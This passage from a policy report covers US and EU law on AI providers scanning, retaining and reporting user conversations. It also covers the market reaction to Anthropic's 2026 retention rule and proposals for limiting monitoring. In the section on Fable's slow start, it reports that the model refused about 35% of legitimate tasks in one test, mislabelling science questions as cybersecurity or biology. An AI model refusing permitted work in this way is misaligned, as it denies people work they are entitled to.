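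Coded data are harder to classify. In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and a banking agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded comments can be personal data for the sender, who holds the key, but are not always personal data for the recipient. In 2016, the court had treated visitors' network addresses as personal data for a website operator that could legally obtain the visitors' identities from their internet companies. An authority that can order a provider to name a coded user is in a similar position, so the code would probably be personal data for that authority.

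Account 8841 would fall outside the GDPR if it belonged to a large company and revealed nothing about an individual. If it belonged to a self-employed translator, the signal would amount to accusing an identifiable person of a cyberattack.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change because they thought it would narrow people's protection. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and member states adopt it, and even then it would be little help to an authority that could demand the names.

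#### The legal basis

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, even when the result is an anonymous total. Consent is poorly suited because a fraudster would refuse it. A legal obligation is the strongest basis for regular reporting, but it must come from EU law or a member state's law, not an American statute.

A company can also rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data if people's rights do not outweigh it. Preventing fraud on its own service can qualify. According to the GDPR's preamble, so can reporting possible crimes to a competent authority in individual cases. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta could not in principle claim a legitimate interest in gathering data to share with law enforcement, because policing was unrelated to its business. A provider can probably scan for its own security and report an attack plan it discovers,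 but it would have trouble justifying a system run mainly to supply the police.

Conversations often include information about health, religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) explains that chatbots' flattering, humanlike manner encourages people to disclose such things. To process this information, the provider would need an exception under the GDPR as well as a legitimate interest.

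The GDPR also allows data on criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under official control or with specific legal authorisation and safeguards. It is debatable whether this rule covers an unconfirmed classifier flag. A file that names users as suspected fraudsters comes much closer to being covered than a weekly count does. A law could clearly permit providers to keep such a file.

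Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, might provide a legal basis for some referrals. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot or a model API is a hosting service remains unsettled. The Act also prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users transmit or store. Together, these rules resemble the American distinction between reporting and searching.

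#### Sending data abroad

If an EU company sends a French user's conversation to an American authority, the GDPR's rules on transfers also apply. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework lets European companies send personal data to certified American companies, but it doesn't cover transfers directly to the FBI. An order from a foreign court or agency is not sufficient without an international agreement or another ground for the transfer in the GDPR.

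There are exceptions for protecting someone's life and for important public interests recognised by EU or national law. An urgent warning about a planned shooting could qualify, but a weekly feed of named suspects almost certainly could not. An EU authority could avoid much of the difficulty by receiving the signals itself and sharing only anonymous totals with its American counterpart.

### Prohibitions and open questions

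The Stored Communications Act (SCA) prohibits the providers it covers from voluntarily disclosing a customer's text unless an exception applies. Congress could add an exception for telemetry, but it could not authorise unreasonable searches, because the Fourth Amendment overrides ordinary statutes. The rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights likewise bind EU legislators.

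Other obstacles exist only because legal questions remain unanswered, and removing them would not require anyone to read more conversations. The Department of Justice could update its 2014 paper to cover totals from classifiers, and European data protection authorities could say what privacy budget makes a count anonymous. Congress could define which AI services the SCA covers and give safety signals the same protection from lawsuits that bank reports have.

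| Disclosure | United States | European Union | Certainty | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy total over many customers | Probably allowed if it reveals nothing about any one customer | The total is probably anonymous; compiling it still needs a legal basis | Fairly high for the total, lower for the scanning behind it | Guidance on classifier counts and privacy budgets |
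| Safety signal about a business account, sent to an authority | Prohibited without consent, an emergency or another exception, if the SCA applies | Often outside the GDPR; inside it if the signal points to a person | Moderate; coverage of AI providers is unsettled | A definition in the SCA, a consent clause in API contracts, or a new exception |
| The same signal, sent to another provider | Allowed if the label is a record and not content; antitrust limits apply | As above, plus EU competition law | Low | A sharing law that covers fraud as well as cyber threats |
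| User's conversation about an imminent attack | Allowed in a good-faith emergency | Probably allowed in an individual case | High for US police, lower for transfers abroad | Clear rules on warning foreign police |
| User's conversation about a minor fraud | Prohibited without consent, legal process or another exception, if the SCA applies | Possible in an individual case; no basis for routine reporting without a law | Fairly high | A statute, within constitutional limits |
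| Scan of all conversations that the government orders | Probably a government search; a narrow safety purpose might save it | General monitoring duties are unlawful for services under the Digital Services Act | Moderate; no court has ruled on AI chats | Court rulings; a statute alone could not settle it |

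## Market evidence on the cost of monitoring

No US or EU law yet requires AI providers to scan every conversation, so customers who object to one provider's closer monitoring can buy elsewhere. Anthropic imposed closer monitoring in June 2026 with its 30-day retention rule, then softened the rule within three months. The dispute over the rule is the best available evidence of what monitoring costs a provider, though complaints are much easier to find than lost sales.

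### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

Anthropic had prepared the change for months, and by April 2026 it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. When the rule took effect on 9 June, Anthropic said that stored conversations would expose attacks spread over many requests and help it find and reduce false alarms, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

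Regulated businesses objected for practical reasons. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing, as Anthropic later acknowledged. Many of these businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security observed that these businesses objected only to Anthropic's staff doing the review, not to review itself.

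In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential but warned that it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Its announcement criticised unnamed "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

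The next day, news came out that Anthropic would let customers store the logs themselves. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers. The customers' objections therefore explain the change better than OpenAI's offer does, though the offer may have affected the timing.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for customer-held logs, and a temporary ZDR exemption for its Fable models. The EFS beta followed in November. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a reversal under pressure from businesses, but its headline overstates the change, because 30 days' retention remains the default. The temporary exemption is the more telling concession, because Anthropic went without checks across requests that it had just called essential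 in order to keep regulated customers.

### Refusals, complaints and lost sales

Microsoft was one of two named organisations that held back because of the retention rule. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported on 11 June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the retention terms. Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Yet a Microsoft support page offers the same model to business Copilot customers as an optional preview with data retention. Microsoft seems to have been more worried about protecting its own secrets than about selling the model.

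The ARC Prize Foundation runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning and keeps some questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It requires zero data retention (ZDR) from every provider it tests, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports. The refusal cost Anthropic little money, but it shows that a rule meant to improve safety can obstruct independent testing of the same model.

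Other reports of refusals give no figures. The AI Daily Brief wrote that businesses "started hitting the exits almost immediately", and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says many declined to use Fable 5. Anthropic's statement that many customers found retention difficult is stronger evidence, though the company made it while announcing the remedy. In a testimonial on the same page, one customer said the new safeguards let it use AI in regulated and sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. The old rule had prevented or delayed that sale, but nobody has published the number of such cases.

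Spending data show no mass departure from Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which tracks business payments, found that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August, up 0.34 percentage points from July, and that its lead over other AI companies widened. The same letter refers to "mediocre adoption of Fable 5", but Ramp's figure counts every business that pays Anthropic, so it would include a bank that refused Fable and kept using an older Claude model. Anthropic had also exempted the latest version of Opus, its next model line down, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, so customers could avoid the retention rule without leaving the company.

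Fable's slow start has other possible causes:

- Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release (CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* gives the date). Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, notes that access returned on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged.
- The model turned away legitimate work. In one test of long tasks, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of them, labelling science questions as cybersecurity or biology.
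- It was expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Later sales figures won't settle the matter either, because Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 and made a 75% cut to the price of reusing text the model had already processed on the day it announced the ZDR exemption (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

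Anthropic could separate these effects by using its billing data to compare customers that received the ZDR exemption on 1 September with similar customers that had never had ZDR. Both groups got the new model and the lower price, but only the first got relief from retention. If Fable's share of spending rose by ten percentage points in the first group and four in the second, retention would account for about six points. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports lost or delayed sales of one model to regulated customers, but does not show that many of them switched to OpenAI.

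### Why a company avoids monitoring alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a "collective action problem". If one developer holds back while others continue with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The same reasoning applies to data retention, though the passage doesn't discuss it.

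Suppose companies A and B each earn $100 million a year from business customers. Monitoring costs a company $5 million. If only one of them monitors, both gain $8 million, because it warns the other about criminals and the industry suffers fewer scandals. If both monitor, they can connect their findings, and each gains $20 million. But a company that monitors alone loses customers worth $20 million to its competitor. In millions of dollars, the profits are:

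| | B monitors | B does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **A monitors** | A 115, B 115 | A 83, B 128 |
| **A does not monitor** | A 128, B 83 | A 100, B 100 |

If B monitors, A earns 128 by not monitoring and 115 by monitoring. If B doesn't, A earns 100 by not monitoring and 83 by monitoring. A earns more by not monitoring in both cases, and the same is true of B. Neither therefore monitors, and each earns 100, although each would earn 115 if both monitored.

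A rule that fines either company $18 million for failing to monitor would change this. If B monitors, A would earn $110 million without monitoring, down from $128 million, and $115 million with it. If B doesn't monitor, A would earn $82 million without monitoring and $83 million with it. Monitoring would then be A's better choice whatever B does. The rule would have to define adequate monitoring, because a company could otherwise comply with a classifier that almost never raises an alarm.

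Customers may also leave for models that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose each company loses $8 million of business to open-weight or foreign models, and enough misuse moves with it to cut the gain from joint detection from $20 million to $10 million. Each company then earns 100 − 5 + 10 − 8 = $97 million, less than with no monitoring, and the misuse that moved is harder to detect. Ramp describes business use of cheaper models as a threat to the big American AI companies, and much of its monthly letter *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* is about Chinese and open-source models. A rule limited to the most capable models would drive away fewer customers, since the alternatives are weaker. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a "race to the bottom".

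Customer-held logs can give companies a reason to monitor even without a law requiring it. In an invented example, customers mind these logs much less, so a company monitoring alone loses $2 million of business instead of $20 million. It then earns $101 million, slightly more than the $100 million it would earn if neither it nor its competitor monitored. If its competitor already monitors, joining in raises its profit from $110 million to $115 million. Such incentives may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both began building these systems within a few months. OpenAI competed by offering a more private form of monitoring and never proposed going without it.

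In this example, however, monitoring alone pays only while the lost business stays below $3 million. A feed to a public authority could easily push the loss above that, because the banks accepted EFS on the understanding that their own staff would handle the alerts. A provider is therefore unlikely to volunteer such a feed before its competitors do.

### Confidential figures, liability and false alarms

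#### Usage figures

A competitor could estimate the provider's revenue from the customer and request figures used to calculate a rate of misuse, and a breakdown by industry would show its sales team which industries to target. Anthropic's shares have been trading since November, so a regulator's table showing a fall in active customers could move the share price before the company reported its own results.

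Keeping some of this information secret protects little, because Ramp already publishes monthly estimates of each company's share of business customers, including 42.4% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI in one letter. An authority could reasonably publish misuse rates and keep the breakdown by industry confidential.

#### Knowledge and liability

When a company's monitoring detects harm, it also creates evidence that the company knew, because the alert is a record that would not otherwise exist. Suppose EFS alerts an insurer to a stolen key on Monday, the thief breaks into a supplier on Wednesday, and the insurer's security team doesn't open the alert until Friday. The supplier's lawyers will ask why nobody acted in the two days before the break-in. Anthropic, which gets its own alert without the text, could face the same question.

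A law could protect companies that review each alert within a fixed time and act reasonably on what they find. The time limit matters because companies would have less reason to read alerts if they were protected just for receiving them.

#### False accusations

Agents' Last Exam shows how often a cautious classifier can misjudge difficult but legitimate work. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions overall. A scientist whose question is mistakenly sent to a weaker model loses some time. If the same mistake sent a signal to an authority, her employer could be investigated, and a customer that learned of this might well change providers.

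Customer-held logs may make such mistakes harder to correct. Reducing false alarms was one of Anthropic's original reasons for keeping conversations, but under EFS the stored text can't be used to train classifiers, as Pogorelec reports. Anthropic would depend on customers to send it examples of false alarms, which some customers may not be allowed to share.

#### Storage, review and foreign rules

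Storing API traffic costs little compared with processing it. A customer that sends Fable 10,000 requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of input, pays about $300,000 a month for that input at the base price. The text takes up roughly 120 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at a typical cloud price of two or three cents per gigabyte. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider also bills the customer for reading, writing and moving the data. Metz reported that Anthropic expects these fees to be "immaterial", which still seems right.

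Reviewing alerts costs far more. If an insurer receives 20 alerts a week and each takes three hours to investigate, it needs one and a half full-time analysts. A large bank already employs such analysts, but a company with 30 employees probably doesn't, so a scheme that relied on customers' verdicts would get its best information from the largest firms.

International businesses also have to consider where their data is processed and who controls its storage. Microsoft warns on its support page that its preview models may process data outside a customer's "geographic boundaries", and that for models with retention, the model's provider controls the storage. The GDPR covers only personal data and allows storage that has a legal basis, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too strong. The Next Web more accurately describes retention by the provider as "awkward to sign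 off". Telemetry would add to the work if France, Japan and California each wanted a count of refund scams under a different definition. One country might also order a provider to keep an alert secret while another required it to inform the person concerned.

### Monitoring that expands

Customers can put a price on most of these costs and negotiate over them, but the civil-liberties objection also concerns people who have no say in the contract. A system built to find biological weapons plans can be redirected to search for something else by changing a definition. Critics of Apple's photo-matching plan feared similar repurposing. Language models make the change easier because they can look for almost any subject someone can describe.

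*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has published the criteria it uses to decide that something is "unsafe". It contrasts this with ordinary cloud hosting, where customers expect the host to leave their data alone unless a warrant or court order requires otherwise. Forrester's analysts concluded from the June rule that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent ideas. Anthropic attributed the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June to the US government, which shows that the government already has influence over these products. It could use that influence to press for a new category of alert.

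Police misuse of licence-plate data is a recent warning from outside AI. The Next Web reported that Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to US police, cut its data retention to seven days in August after dozens of cases of abuse. Officers had access to data collected for legitimate investigations and used it for other purposes.

People may also stop asking sensitive questions, even if nobody ever reads the answers. A man who wants to know whether his brother's drug use is dangerous, or a woman planning to leave a violent husband, has no practical way to check what a monitoring system looks for. In the retention dispute, ARC Prize withheld its questions and banks withheld their clients' files because they distrusted the storage, but the dispute doesn't show how individuals behave.

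Customer-held logs could make monitoring worse for employees. Anthropic says its business customers have long monitored staff for "insider risk" and wanted help extending this to AI agents. If an accountant asks Claude how to copy suspicious invoices for a regulator, a classifier may flag the request as data theft. Under EFS, the alert would go to the employer she is reporting, though she might prefer that it go to a reviewer at Anthropic.

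#### Narrow purposes

Critics predict that the system would expand to new uses, and the usual reply is to limit it to a few grave harms and ban any other use. EFS already looks for only a few kinds of serious misuse. A law could fix such a list and publish the definitions, which would at least make any expansion visible. But the list would leave out consumer fraud, the harm for which private counts work best, and adding fraud would be just such an expansion. Legislators could also extend the list hastily after an attack.

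#### Independent control of queries

An independent board could approve every new query before providers ran it. This would stop an official from quietly adding a subject, provided the board could reject a query and publish its reasons. It would need members who understood both classifiers and politics, because a query for "accounts coordinating public disorder" could match people organising a lawful strike as well as people planning a riot. The board could not prevent a new statute from bypassing it.

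#### Deletion

Deleting data quickly limits what anyone can misuse later, but it also limits detection. A seven-day limit like Flock's would have erased most of the records of the three-week misuse of a stolen API key before the misuse ended. The exceptions for flagged conversations and court orders weaken the promise of deletion. Neither company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on its customers' servers.

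#### Public audit

Outside auditors could check that the software searches only for approved harms and that alerts contain only the permitted fields. The rules for external review of risk reports in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are a useful model. Reviewers see text that the public version leaves out, publish their disagreements, and comment on whether the company was right to withhold that text. But a review may not happen if it is optional, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) shows when it notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so.

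A monitoring law could set fixed dates for audits and require the auditor to publish the number of queries, alerts and confirmed false alarms. Those figures would help customers and the public judge whether the system had expanded. They would not include questions people decided not to ask. Researchers would have to study those separately, for example with surveys before and after a monitoring rule took effect.
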